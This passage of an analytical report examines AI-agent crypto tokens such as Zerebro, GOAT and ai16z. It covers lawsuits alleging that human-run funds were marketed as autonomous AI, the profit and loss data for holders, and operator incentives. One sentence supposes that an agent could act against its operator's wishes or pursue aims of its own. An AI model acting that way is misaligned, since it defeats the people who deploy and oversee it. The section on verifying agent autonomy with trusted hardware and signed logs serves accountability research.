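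The 5 SOL purchase is hard to reconcile with Yu's description of a wallet with just enough SOL for fees, because 5 SOL is about 250 times the network cost of a basic launch. Either Zerebro's wallet created the coin and also bought 15% of it, in which case Yu left out the most important financial fact about the launch, or another wallet made the purchase and Zerebro did not create the coin. The ledger doesn't show which is true.

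Beckwith goes much further, alleging that no autonomous agent ever existed and that everything attributed to Zerebro needed human configuration, scripting and manual oversight. The second claim doesn't prove the first, because every agent needs somebody to configure it, and one that a person supervises can still write its own posts. The complaint also dismisses ZerePy, the project's toolkit for building agents, as placeholder files, yet it reproduces a chart that shows months of changes to the toolkit's public code. It is more persuasive about the founders' purchases than about what the software could do.

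The token's price later collapsed, according to the suit described in ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death*. In May 2025, Yu appeared to kill himself during a livestream. An obituary and a new coin, LLJEFFY, followed. A post on his account said his death had triggered the coin's launch. A reporter for The San Francisco Standard found him alive at his parents' house, according to Protos' *Zerebro founder Jeffy Yu faked his suicide*. According to the complaint, LLJEFFY peaked at about $100 million before losing more than 99% of its value.

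### Does hyperstition explain the prices?

Yu attributes the success of such coins to hyperstition, a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. In hyperstition, a fiction spreads, people act on it, and their actions make it real. Ayrey also uses the word, as a verb, when he urges people to fill the training data of future models with hopeful stories.

Ordinary speculation already includes a loop of this kind. People buy a coin because they expect others to buy it later at a higher price, and their purchases push the price up, which for a while proves them right. They don't have to believe any story about the coin. Hyperstition would add to this explanation only if belief in the fiction itself also affected prices.

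There is little sign that belief in the Goatse Gospel drove demand for GOAT. Blockworks observed that buyers could justify picking this coin out of millions because AI agents had spent months on the joke. This fits the ordinary account, in which a good story helps speculators settle on the same coin. The crash after the typo shows that buyers did care whether an AI was writing the posts. But whether an AI wrote them did not depend on how many people believed it, and traders were reacting to what they took for bad news about the product.

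LLJEFFY is a harder case for the theory. People believed, or at least traded on, a story that Yu was dead. Their trading raised the token's price but did not make the story true.

Only about one pump.fun launch in 500 graduated within a day in Kamat's data, and most of the others also came with a name, a picture and a joke. Anyone who studies only the successful coins will therefore find stories that seem to have come true. Yu credits Zerebro's $13 million to viral memes, "psychological anchoring" and community engagement, but measures none of them. Beckwith also alleges that the founders' own wallets were supplying liquidity for the token from 28 October, which would have helped the market look healthy regardless of what anyone believed. To test the effect of an agent's promotion, researchers could launch many similar coins and have the agent promote a random selection of them.

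Hyperstition works better as an explanation of how the theme spread. In July 2024 Truth Terminal presented itself as an AI with big plans and a need for money, which was mostly play-acting. People responded by sending it Bitcoin, making a coin based on its posts and filling a wallet in its name. By the end of October the chatbot did have a fortune attached to it, although Ayrey held the keys. Speculation explains why GOAT's price rose, but not why the coin's theme was an imaginary species of goat.

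### One coin adopted, one said to be made

| | GOAT | ZEREBRO, according to Yu | ZEREBRO, according to *Beckwith v. Yu* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the token | An anonymous person | Zerebro, through pump.fun's web page | Yu and Cortes |
| Who promoted it | Truth Terminal, its traders and the press | Zerebro | Yu and Cortes |
| Who controlled the wallet | Ayrey | Zerebro, after people supplied the wallet | Yu and Cortes |
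| Purchase at launch | Not documented | None mentioned | About 15% of the supply |

Zerebro reportedly created its own token, while Truth Terminal only approved of one. This is weak evidence that Zerebro is more independent, because a person could fill in pump.fun's form in a minute and buyers would get the same coin. Even if Yu's account is accurate in every detail, people had given Zerebro a wallet, funds and tools for launching a token.

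Truth Terminal's part in GOAT would have been harder to replace, although it did not use the launchpad. DL News pointed out that two chatbots, rather than the coin's creator, had rediscovered the goatse meme. A third, Truth Terminal, had spent months spreading it. Without these chatbots, there would have been no Goatseus Maximus to name a coin after, and traders would have had no odd, popular account to win over.

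## Was ai16z run by an AI, and why did its token collapse?

ai16z launched on 24 October 2024, the day before Zerebro's coin, as a venture fund on Solana that an AI was supposed to run. In its first week, at least, no AI ran it. The project's own notes describe software that could post on X but could not yet trade. Whether an AI took over later is unknown. The token's market capitalisation peaked at about $2.7 billion in January 2025 and then fell by more than 99%, with most of the loss coming in a crash that hit agent tokens in general. A buyer sued in April 2026, and the case ended before any court had ruled on the allegations.

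### A fund with an AI for a manager

Shaw Walters, a programmer in San Francisco, named the fund after a16z, short for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its AI manager, Marc AIndreessen, was a parody of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, who had given Truth Terminal its $50,000. The fund was a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group whose token holders vote on how to use shared money.

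Walters raised the money on Daos.fun, a site for starting such funds. Buyers there exchange crypto for a fund's tokens, and its manager trades with the proceeds for a fixed period (a year for ai16z). Holders of a successful fund's tokens can then redeem them for its assets or sell them to someone else. Unlike most meme coins, an ai16z token therefore came with a claim on assets, but the claim was small. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z* (2024) put the fund's assets at about $1 million three days after launch. The tokens had briefly been worth $96.6 million after Andreessen posted about the fund, so there was about one cent of assets for each dollar of market value. Most of those assets were tokens of another agent, Degen Spartan AI, which Walters had made earlier.

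The AI was supposed to invest on advice from ai16z's members. According to *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), ai16z's notes on a public discussion, the AI would track how much it would have made by following each person's recommendations, and raise or lower that person's trust score accordingly. Members who held more tokens would also have more influence.

One early buyer could have had a lot of influence under this system. In a recap of its first week, ai16z reproduced a post by a man known as Elijah, who had spent 80 SOL (then less than $16,000) and received 17% of the supply. He gave some of his tokens to Walters, who had failed to buy any, and pledged 11% of the supply to a fund for developers. Elijah had earlier lost money on Degen Spartan AI and suspected a scam, partly because its posts seemed too "human-like", but an hour-long call with Walters changed his mind.

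### What the AI could do

Buyers learned different things about the AI depending on where they looked. The Daos.fun page described the fund as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". In its founding statement, signed by the AI character, ai16z (2024) promised "a high degree of autonomy" from the early stages. But the notes from the next day show that developers were still working on the bot's ability to swap tokens. Autonomous trading was expected "in the near future", when human intervention would be "minimized". Two days later, according to the recap, the software was running on test servers, and Walters's team planned to move on to simulated trades and then real ones.

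People also handled much of the other work. ai16z (2024) reported in its 1 November update that human partners were managing the DAO's X account. The tokens set aside for developers were in a multi-signature wallet, which requires signatures from several keys to release them.

Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported within a week of the launch that people operated the whole fund. The article offers little evidence beyond stating that a human held the keys, and it seems to confuse the tokens' market value with the fund's assets. But the project's notes support the article's main point.

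Buyers had a practical reason to care whether an AI was in charge. One supporter quoted in the recap argued that an AI manager was safer than a human one because "it doesn't need to rug you to buy a lambo" ("rug" means run off with buyers' money). That argument works only if the AI controls the money, because if a person holds the keys, buyers still have to trust that person.

The project later made a stronger claim. ElizaOS's web page *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, which listed more than $25 million under management, said that AI agents were already using the DAO's assets to "execute precise trade strategies". That seems optimistic given other evidence. In a September 2025 digest of the project's Discord discussions, ElizaOS (2025) noted users' frustration that DegenAI, the project's trading agent, was still in beta after nearly a year. The Eliza team also told Yu and colleagues that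 "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. An agent can make real trades autonomously even if it is in beta or trades poorly, but none of this evidence shows that an AI had taken charge of the fund.

### Why the token collapsed

ai16z's market capitalisation peaked at $2.72 billion on 9 January 2025, by Yu and colleagues' count. The complaint in the later lawsuit puts the peak a week earlier, at a little over $2.6 billion. The fund's assets never exceeded $23 million in Yu and colleagues' data, so at the peak buyers were paying at least $118 for each dollar in the treasury. Some may have thought the ElizaOS software justified the difference, but the token gave them no ownership of the software.

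Andreessen Horowitz demanded that the project change its name. *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (Castro, 2026) reports that Walters announced the new name, ElizaOS, on 26 January. Losing the famous name may have hurt the price, but it can't have started the fall, because the token had already dropped 39% within eight days of its peak, by the complaint's figures. It was down 92% by March.

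ai16z's fall was ordinary for an agent token. Yu and colleagues found that the tokens they studied lost between 88% and 99% of their peak value, and 93% on average, after nearly all of them had peaked within a few weeks of each other. SOL's largest fall over the study period was 54%. A cause specific to ai16z, such as the rename or sales by its insiders, doesn't easily explain why so many other tokens fell at the same time. But ai16z accounted for more than 80% of the group's combined peak value, so its fall may have dragged some of the others down.

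The simplest explanation for the collapse is that the token's price depended on a steady supply of excited buyers, which ran out across the whole sector. The treasury was far too small to support the price after that.

The move to a new token came later, in October and November 2025. The official reason was to let the token work across Solana, Base and Ethereum (Miller, 2025, *Eliza Labs Transitions to $elizaOS*). The total supply grew from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion, so holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share. According to the complaint, they were entitled to only six, or 60% of the new supply. Someone with 1% of the old tokens would then own 0.6% of the new ones. Private investors got 15% of the new supply, the team and contributors got 10%, and the remaining 15% went to entities that the defendants controlled.

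In its first week, ai16z had assured buyers that Walters could not create more tokens on his own, but that assurance applied to the old token. A migration gets around any such limit because whoever issues the replacement token can set its supply and decide who receives it.

Dilution added to holders' losses, but most of the losses had come more than six months earlier. When the suit began, an ELIZAOS token traded at about $0.00055, according to Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud*. Six ELIZAOS tokens, the equivalent of one ai16z token, were worth about a third of a cent, down from ai16z's peak of $2.48.

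### The lawsuit and the settlement

Gorka Pikabea, a buyer who lives in Spain, filed the suit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York in April 2026. His law firm, Burwick Law, proposed a class action on behalf of everyone who had bought the token since its launch, and identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses with losses. The defendants were Walters, his company Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the DAO and 50 unnamed parties.

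Pikabea accused the defendants of false advertising and deceptive business practices, each under both New York and California law. He also alleged negligent misrepresentation (carelessly making a false statement that others rely on) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). None of these claims depends on whether the token was a security.

The central allegation was that Walters and other insiders controlled a fund they had advertised as autonomous. According to ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, the complaint cites the Protos article on this point, which is weak support because Protos had no inside access. Pikabea also described the project's website, documentation and public code as a facade. That goes too far if it means there was no real software, because other developers built agents with ElizaOS. But their use of ElizaOS doesn't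 prove that ai16z used it to run the fund.

His allegations about trading are more specific. He said Walters announced in November 2024 that ai16z would not create a new coin, despite having already worked on one for at least two weeks. The coin, ELIZA, came out on 19 November and passed $80 million in market capitalisation within an hour. An older coin called eliza fell by about 87%. A wallet linked to an ai16z partner known as "Logan" allegedly sold its holdings just before Walters's announcement. The complaint also lists three insider sales near the top of the market, worth about $9.8 million in total. Anyone can check the sales on the blockchain, but it doesn't show who owned the wallets or what the owners knew.

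Eliza Labs was already in trouble when the suit was filed. A project digest of 12 April from ElizaOS (2026) reported that Walters was closing the company because of market conditions, missed revenue targets and a treasury heading towards zero. The earliest filing date in published accounts is 16 April, but the legal dispute may have begun earlier. On 23 April, ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) quoted a core developer as saying that the project's X account had been inactive for nearly a month because lawyers had advised silence about the suit. If that is right, the team knew a claim was coming when it announced the closure.

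The two sides settled. On 4 August Walters wrote on X that the foundation behind the token had given the rest of its treasury and all its other money to a group of holders represented by Burwick Law. He called their claim "ridiculous" and said the project could not afford to fight it. "The token is dead. Completely," he wrote, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The foundation was closing, and holders should expect no buybacks or other support. Walters planned to continue working on the software, which he said he owned, and never to link it to a token again.

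The settlement is poor evidence about the truth of the allegations. A defendant with no money may settle a weak claim to avoid legal fees, and a plaintiff with a strong claim may accept very little if the defendant can't pay more. Yu and colleagues found about $139,000 under the agent's management at the end of November 2025, although the foundation may have held money elsewhere. The settlement amount isn't public, and no terms had appeared in public filings as of 5 August. A settlement that binds a whole class in a US federal court needs a judge's approval, so this one probably covered only the holders who agreed to it.

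Walters also wrote in his own defence that he had held tokens worth $25 million and could have sold them to his followers, but kept them until they were worthless. He would have received much less than $25 million if he had sold them all at once, because such a large sale in a shallow pool would have pushed the price down. But a founder who meant to cheat buyers would probably have sold some tokens, so his account counts in his favour if it is accurate. It doesn't answer the main allegations, however. Castro points out that the complaint's insider-trading claims concern other people's wallets. Walters could also have misled buyers about the AI without selling any tokens.

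### What a public wallet can show

Yu and colleagues found three projects trading with pooled money: ai16z's Eliza agent, a fund agent called Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real funds. All three had public wallets, but the available records don't show whether a person was signing the trades.

A transaction's signature is a number computed from the details of the transfer and the wallet's private key, so a person clicking a button and an agent running on a server would produce equally valid signatures. The ledger doesn't record who chose a trade or why.

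Outsiders can look for indirect clues in the timing of a wallet's trades. A wallet that trades at all hours, or within a second of a relevant post, probably isn't run by hand. But a simple script with no AI can trade this way, as can an agent carrying out a person's order. Slow, irregular trading doesn't prove that a human is in control either, since a language model may act only when its software prompts it.

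Even proof that an agent had signed every trade would not show that it had chosen the trades itself. ai16z intended people to recommend purchases to its AI. If the AI bought whatever its most trusted adviser suggested, the adviser would in effect be choosing the trades.

### What trusted hardware could and could not prove

From the day it launched, ai16z said it eventually wanted to run its AI in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change it. It also computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if the code is altered, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The signed result is called an attestation. If the developer has published the code, anyone can compute its fingerprint and check it against the signed one.

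A trading agent could use this to prove that nobody else was signing its trades. The program would generate the wallet's private key inside the sealed area and include the wallet's address in the attestation. If the code has no function that reveals the key, every transaction from that address must have come from the program, so the operator could not make a trade by hand and credit it to the AI. For ai16z, this would have settled the most basic dispute in the lawsuit, but only for trades made after the hardware was in place.

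An attested program can still be under human control. Its code might contain a command that lets the operator order a trade, and the hardware would still attest to that code. Outsiders would have to read the code to find the command. They would also need to know who can install updates, because an operator who can replace the program without changing the wallet can add such a command later.

The language model may be outside the sealed area. In October 2024, ai16z was using a version of Llama through Together, a company that sells access to models running on its own servers. Sealing the agent's software would have protected the part that wrote the prompts and sent the trades, but not the model that was supposed to make the decisions. Developers can also seal the model on suitable hardware, but this adds cost and effort.

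Operators can also feed the program selected messages, withhold others or switch it off. Unless the design prevents it, they may be able to restart the agent from the same point until it makes a choice they like, much as Ayrey could choose among Truth Terminal's branches. Researchers have also broken the seal itself, extracting secrets from several kinds of trusted hardware, often with physical access to the machine. An operator who owns the server has that access.

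Yu and colleagues suggest several measures for future agents, including trusted hardware, signed logs that link each decision to a trade, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a program ran correctly without revealing its private data. None of these could reconstruct how ai16z made its past trades. That would require the server logs, the team's messages and a list of who held the keys. Pikabea's lawyers could have demanded such records during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence, but the case ended first.

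## Who made money on agent tokens and who lost it?

A few thousand wallets made most of the money on agent tokens, and most other holders lost small amounts, according to the most detailed study of holders. In it, Yu and colleagues followed 925,323 wallets across 11 Solana projects, including ai16z, Truth Terminal and Zerebro. At the end of February 2026, the holders were down $191.7 million in total, while the projects' own treasuries were up $34.3 million. The uneven split between winners and losers is probably real, but the $191.7 million figure is much less reliable because most of it comes from one small project whose figures don't add up.

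### How the study measured profit

Yu and colleagues inferred purchases and sales from each wallet's balance at the end of each day, rather than from individual trades. They treated any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale. They then matched sales to purchases using the first in, first out (FIFO) rule, which counts the oldest tokens in a wallet as the first ones sold.

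Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and later another 100 at $3. It sells 150 at $2, and the price then drops to $0.50. Under FIFO, the wallet sells the 100 tokens that cost $1 first, for a gain of $100, then 50 of those that cost $3, for a loss of $50, so its realised profit is $50. The 50 tokens still in the wallet cost $150 and are worth $25, an unrealised loss of $125.

total profit = realised + unrealised = $50 − $125 = −$75

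The matching rule affects only the split between the two parts. The wallet paid $400, received $300 and still holds $25 worth of tokens, so it is $75 down whichever tokens it sold first.

A bigger problem is that the method counts any rise in a balance as a purchase, even if the tokens were a gift, part of a free distribution or newly created. If the first 100 tokens in the example were a gift, the owner paid only $300 and is $25 ahead, but the method still shows a loss of $75.

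The method also misses anyone who buys and sells the same amount within a day. Yu and colleagues think this matters little for ordinary holders. But snipers often have reason to sell on the day they buy, and the method would miss their profits.

### Small losses for most, large gains for a few

About 62% of the wallets had lost money, 28% had made money, and the rest had neither gained nor lost. The top 1% of the 259,016 profitable wallets took 81.4% of all gains. Those 2,590 wallets made $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. The largest single profit was $158.2 million, on ai16z.

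The number of people is smaller than the number of wallets. One person can own many wallets, and the total of 925,323 adds up the 11 projects' counts, so a wallet that held three of the tokens appears three times.

The table shows the six projects that affect the total most. The last column is the mean multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Mean result | Median result | In profit | At a loss | Approximate net result |
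|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | 66.6% | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | 53.8% | +$24.2 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | 65.8% | +$8.5 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$874 | −$1.85 | 26.7% | 63.5% | −$23.7 million |
| ICM | 20,745 | −$723 | −$21.05 | 15.2% | 76.2% | −$15.0 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | 78.1% | −$165.8 million |
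| Five others | 33,793 | −$450 | $0 to −$10.07 | 4.3% to 27.5% | 37.2% to 83.7% | −$15.2 million |

The median loss was never more than about $30, and for GOAT it was one cent, so many of these wallets must have held very little. Two of the smaller projects, Lola and kotopia, had medians of zero because fewer than half of their holders lost money, although the paper's abstract says that median returns were negative on every platform. The paper reports results in dollars, not as a share of what people put in, so a holder who lost $4 may have lost nearly everything they had bet.

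A token's fall from its peak is a poor measure of what its holders lost, because few of them bought at the top. ai16z fell by more than 99%, but its holders lost an average of $14. That average includes the wallet that made $158.2 million. The other holders lost an average of about $500.

Truth Terminal and Zerebro holders made a net gain as a group, although most of them lost money. These totals depend heavily on a few wallets. One GOAT wallet has a recorded loss of $96.8 million, four times the group's net gain. It could belong to an exchange, which holds coins for many customers. This method would count their deposits as purchases, and Yu and colleagues don't describe removing such wallets.

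ai16z has a complication of its own. Holders who swapped their tokens for the replacement in late 2025 would look like sellers, and the study would miss whatever they lost on the new token afterwards. The paper mentions no adjustment for this.

### Why one project dominates the losses

Aiccelerate DAO, a project built on ElizaOS, accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million loss but only about 1% of the wallets. Holders of the other ten tokens were down about $26 million in total, an average of $28 per wallet.

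When a trader loses money by buying high and selling low, the money usually goes to other traders. In Aiccelerate's case, the recorded profits are too small to account for the losses. Only about 620 wallets made a profit, and the largest profit was $28,900. Even if each wallet had made that much, their combined profit would be about $18 million.

Some of the missing money may have gone to same-day traders or fees, or stayed in the liquidity pool. But the token's market capitalisation peaked at $275 million, and the cash behind a token is usually a small fraction of its market capitalisation, so it seems unlikely that buyers paid in $166 million more than sellers took out.

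More likely, some wallets received tokens free or very cheaply when the market price was high. One wallet has a recorded loss of $56.7 million, equal to about a fifth of Aiccelerate's peak market capitalisation. Its owner may be an insider or the project itself rather than an unlucky buyer. The study's method can record an insider's profit as a loss. For example, someone who receives free tokens on a day when they trade at $1 and sells them the next day at 50 cents has made 50 cents per token, but the study would record a 50-cent loss.

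The largest recorded loss in each of the 11 projects adds up to about $280 million, more than the $191.7 million net loss of all 925,323 wallets. If a few of the wallets with these largest losses belong to exchanges or insiders, holders as a group may have lost far less than $191.7 million, or even made money. The share of wallets at a loss is more reliable because a few unusual wallets can hardly change it, though widespread free token distributions could.

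The paper also gives two figures for holders' combined unrealized gains at the market's peak, $2.4 billion in most places and $3.85 billion in one. It gives $2.45 billion for ai16z's holders alone, so the lower figure may be for ai16z and the higher one for all 11 projects. Holders could not have collected either sum, because the pools did not contain that much cash.

Two of the three authors work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm with an interest in making the industry look good. That interest is unlikely to explain such unflattering results, but it may have softened the authors' interpretation. They blame an "immature market structure" and not the people who ran the projects.

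### Did the treasuries gain what holders lost?

The abstract sets the treasuries' gains beside the holders' losses, which makes it look as though money moved from one to the other. The results for individual projects don't fit that reading:

| | Treasury | Holders as a group |
|---|---|---|
| ai16z | Large gain | Small loss |
| Aiccelerate DAO | Gain | Large loss |
| Zerebro | Gain | Gain |
| Truth Terminal | Loss | Gain |

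Treasuries mostly held other projects' tokens, so their results depended on different prices from those that affected people who owned the agent's token. Yu and colleagues conclude that these owners have no reliable way to benefit from a treasury's success.

The treasuries also probably no longer have the $34.3 million. The abstract describes them as retaining their gains, but the ai16z agent managed only about $139,000 at the end of November 2025. The method counts any token that leaves a treasury as a sale at the market price. A project that gave tokens to its developers while prices were high would therefore show a profit, even though it received nothing for them.

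Most of the treasuries were very small compared with the tokens' valuations. Yu and colleagues compared ten projects, this time including three on Virtuals, and found that peak market capitalisation was more than 10 times peak treasury value for eight of them. The ratio was 118 for ai16z, about 1,600 for Aiccelerate and about 10,000 for Axelrod, whose treasury never exceeded $2,244. Yu and colleagues also put Vader AI above 10,000, but their table gives about 5,200. By contrast, kotopia's token was never worth much more than the project's assets.

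Yu and colleagues contrast these ratios with those of established crypto services such as Uniswap and the lending service Aave, which are below 1. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the assets in Aave belong to its depositors, not to holders of its token. Listed companies that exist to hold crypto are a better comparison. Their shares trade at one to three times the value of their assets, so even by that standard ai16z was extremely expensive at its peak.

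### How far the comparison with a Ponzi scheme goes

Yu and colleagues write that the pattern of gains and losses in agent tokens resembles the one researchers have found in Ponzi and pyramid schemes on blockchains. They call the comparison "descriptive rather than accusatory", since agent projects, unlike Ponzi schemes, don't necessarily promise fixed returns or plan to pay early buyers with later buyers' money.

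Concentrated gains are weak evidence of a Ponzi scheme, because lotteries and start-up investing produce them too. Agent tokens resemble one more closely in where the money comes from. An agent token that pays no income can make its early buyers richer only if later buyers pay more, and when new buyers stop coming, the remaining holders can't all get their money out. The same is true of any meme coin, including one a person launched without an agent. In a Ponzi scheme the organiser also lies about the source of the returns, and prices and wallet balances can't show whether anyone did that here.

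### Did agent tokens do worse than other coins?

Agent tokens did much worse than SOL, the currency most buyers used to pay for them. $100 of SOL bought at the peak fell 54% to $46, while $100 of agent tokens fell 93% on average, to $7. But SOL is far larger and more established, and small coins usually swing more, so other meme coins are a fairer comparison.

Meme coins as a whole fell less than agent tokens. CoinGecko's *2025 State of Memecoins Report* (2025) puts their total value at $150.6 billion in December 2024 and $47.2 billion in November 2025, a drop of 69%. Nearly half of the November 2025 total is Dogecoin, which dates from 2013. That total also includes coins launched after the peak, so the 69% drop understates how far the coins that existed at the peak fell.

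Among the largest coins, meme coins also seem to have done better than AI tokens, but one coin, Ribbita by Virtuals, accounts for most of the gap. In Lim (2025), *Major Crypto Narratives Record -77% to +186% Returns in 2025*, the ten largest meme coins returned −31.6% on average for the year to 22 December, against −50.2% for the ten largest AI tokens. Ribbita must have gained at least 85% to produce that meme coin average, because the other nine lost between 44.6% and 82.5%, close to the range for nearly all the AI tokens.

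Ribbita is itself an agent token. Yu and colleagues include it in their comparison of valuations but not in their analysis of holders, which excludes all Virtuals tokens because buyers must first acquire VIRTUAL. The holder analysis therefore omits at least one agent token that rose a great deal in 2025. The study's peak valuation for Ribbita, $428,160 in October 2024, also looks wrong for a coin that was among the ten largest meme coins a year later.

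Newer meme coins fell about as far as agent tokens. Abdulwahab's *Solana Meme Coins Plummet By 91%* shows GOAT down 88% from its high, while PNUT, a coin about a squirrel, was down 91% and POPCAT, a cat coin, was down 85%. The Defiant's *Solana AI Tokens Look to Mount Comeback* lists three agent tokens outside Yu and colleagues' sample that fell by similar amounts (77%, 90% and 93%).

The most similar token with data on its holders is TRUMP, the US president's meme coin, which launched in January 2025 just as agent tokens were peaking. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Close to a million investors of the Trump memecoin lost ...*, cites the analytics firm Nansen's finding that about two thirds of 1.48 million wallets had lost money by the end of June 2026, a combined $3.81 billion. By 7 July the price had fallen to $1.68 from a peak of $75.35. According to The Block's *Nearly 1 million wallets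 are down $3.81 billion on Trump's memecoin* (2026), the losses include those on unsold coins, and fewer than 500,000 wallets were up a combined $4.04 billion.

Holders of TRUMP, a token with no AI agent behind it, fared much like holders of agent tokens. The average losing TRUMP wallet was down about $3,900. The equivalent figure for agent tokens, calculated from Yu and colleagues' totals, is about $4,200, though the doubtful wallets inflate it.

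Traders on pump.fun did no better. Loke reports in *Pump.fun Traders Are Making a Comeback* that 56% to 66% of wallets lost money each month from October 2024 to March 2025, compared with the 62% for agent tokens. The true share of losers was probably higher, because Loke's figures cover only realised results and leave out people still holding worthless coins.

These figures suggest that agent tokens did about as badly as other new meme coins from the same months, and worse than the large, older ones. None of the datasets settles the question, because none compares agent tokens with ordinary coins of the same age and size. Yu and colleagues also studied only projects with an established token and a known treasury, so they missed the many launches that failed at once. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025) found that in the last quarter of 2024, fewer than 2% of pump.fun tokens reached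 a major decentralised exchange.

### The market after the crash

Buying after the crash was also risky. Shen and colleagues followed 275 tokens from projects combining AI agents and blockchains from April 2025, when agent tokens had already lost most of their value, to September 2026. The group lost another 36.4%, almost entirely because surviving tokens fell in price rather than because others disappeared. In a smaller set of 59 surviving projects, the median project kept 21.8% of its April 2025 value, and the median trading or portfolio agent kept only 9%. A few did very well, including Venice.ai and Theoriq, which both rose more than twelvefold.

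Most of the remaining value was in the launchpad's token rather than the agents' own tokens. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals Protocol, the launchpad, had about 90% of their combined market capitalisation. Most tokens of user-facing applications were worth less than $1 million.

Prices are available for agent-themed tokens launched in 2026, but there is little information about who held them. The best-known example is MOLT, named after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It appeared at the end of January and reached a market capitalisation of $93 million. By 3 February it had fallen to $25.7 million, according to *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* in The Defiant. The publication could not establish whether Moltbook was connected to the token.

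In Loke's data, only 30% of pump.fun wallets lost money in March 2026, which seems to show that meme coin traders did far better that year. But Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* puts the figure for the same month at 50.6%. Unsold coins probably explain part of the gap. Loke suggests that the traders who kept losing had left, which would raise the success rate without making the coins any better.

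The most complete accounts for 2026 concern ordinary meme coins. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Names without information*, studied tokens launched between February and June on Four.meme, a launchpad on the BNB Chain network. They did not separate out tokens that agents had launched. They tracked each token for 30 days and drew up a ledger for about 210,000 of them:

| | Result over 30 days |
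|---|---|
| Outside buyers who lost money | −$143.86 million |
| Outside buyers who made money | +$136.20 million |
| Creators, on their own holdings | +$7.02 million |

Unlike in the Aiccelerate figures, total gains and losses here nearly cancel out, as expected when trading mainly moves money from one person to another. The average purchase lost 13.3%. Timing mattered most. The last buyers of a token had returns about 36 percentage points lower than the first buyers, after adjusting for experience and purchase size. An appealing name made almost no difference to returns.

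Most of the losers' money went to other buyers rather than to the creators. But the creators' share may be larger than the ledger shows, because Cao and colleagues could not detect creators who bought their own tokens through wallets not visibly linked to them.

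## How do the interests of agent, operator and holders conflict?

An operator can profit from a token that loses its holders most of their money. Even without a lasting rise in the price, the operator can earn a lot from trading fees, from selling tokens bought cheaply at launch and from trading on advance knowledge of the agent's posts. The launches described so far can all be explained without supposing that the agent acted against its operator's wishes or pursued aims of its own, though an agent could do either.

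### The principal-agent problem

Economists study conflicts of this kind as principal-agent problems. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and make some decisions on the principal's behalf. The standard example is a company's shareholders and its manager. To avoid confusion with AI agents, the economists' agent is called the "delegate" here. The delegate usually knows more about the work than the principal does and gains from different things, so the delegate won't always make the decisions the principal would want.

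Jensen and Meckling divide the resulting costs into three parts. The principal spends money to monitor the delegate. The delegate may spend money on "bonding", some guarantee of good behaviour. Whatever the principal still loses is the residual loss. With an agent token, holders can monitor a public wallet, and an operator can offer a bond by locking up its own tokens.

Principal-agent theory fits token holders only loosely, because most of them have no contract with the operator. They can't dismiss the operator, set its pay or demand accounts, which leaves them worse off than shareholders. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a principal who knows as much as the delegate can in theory design a contract that makes good behaviour worthwhile for the delegate, even if the two want different things. Holders also lack that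 information. If an operator published every log and every wallet, holders could better decide whether to buy or sell, but they still couldn't change what the operator earns.

### How an operator profits while holders lose

If people trade $50 million of a token and the operator receives 1% of each trade, the operator earns $500,000. If the price ends 90% lower, someone who bought $10,000 of the token at the start holds tokens worth $1,000, while the operator still has the $500,000.

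Buyers don't need to bring in $50 million for this to happen, because the same money can change hands many times. But the fee leaves traders as a group $500,000 poorer than they would have been without it.

In practice the operator may have to share the fee. On Virtuals, the creator of a graduated token gets 70% of the trading fees and the rest goes to the platform's side, according to Blockworks, so the creator in this example would receive $350,000. If the creator also owns 5% of the supply and the token's market capitalisation falls from $5 million to $500,000, that holding loses $225,000 on paper, which is less than the creator's fee income.

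An operator who depends on trading fees needs people to keep trading the token, while holders need its price to rise. A rising price encourages trading and a crash could end it, so fee income gives the operator no reason to want a crash. But a rumour or a public quarrel may bring in as many trades as good news does, so the operator may earn just as much when the price doesn't rise.

Tokens bought at launch separate the two sides' interests further. Zerebro's launch wallet paid less than $1,000 for 15% of the supply. If the token fell 99% from its $13 million valuation, that share would still be worth $19,500, about twenty times what it cost. Someone who bought at the top would have lost nearly everything.

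Yu and colleagues point out that platforms also earn fees on trading volume, whatever happens to their users. On pump.fun's bonding curve, the platform's 0.95% fee is more than three times the creator's share.

Pump.fun's co-founder Alon Cohen acknowledged part of the problem in January 2026. According to Brave New Coin's *Pump.fun introduces creator fee sharing system to rebalance platform incentives*, he said these fees may have pushed people towards creating coins, which carries little risk, and away from trading them, which carries a lot. ForkLog reports that he called this dangerous. He complained that the fees did too little to encourage trading, which is where pump.fun's own income comes from. The change he announced lets a project split its fees among up to ten wallets, which may spread the money more widely but doesn't make the fees depend on how well holders do.

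### Knowing what the agent will do next

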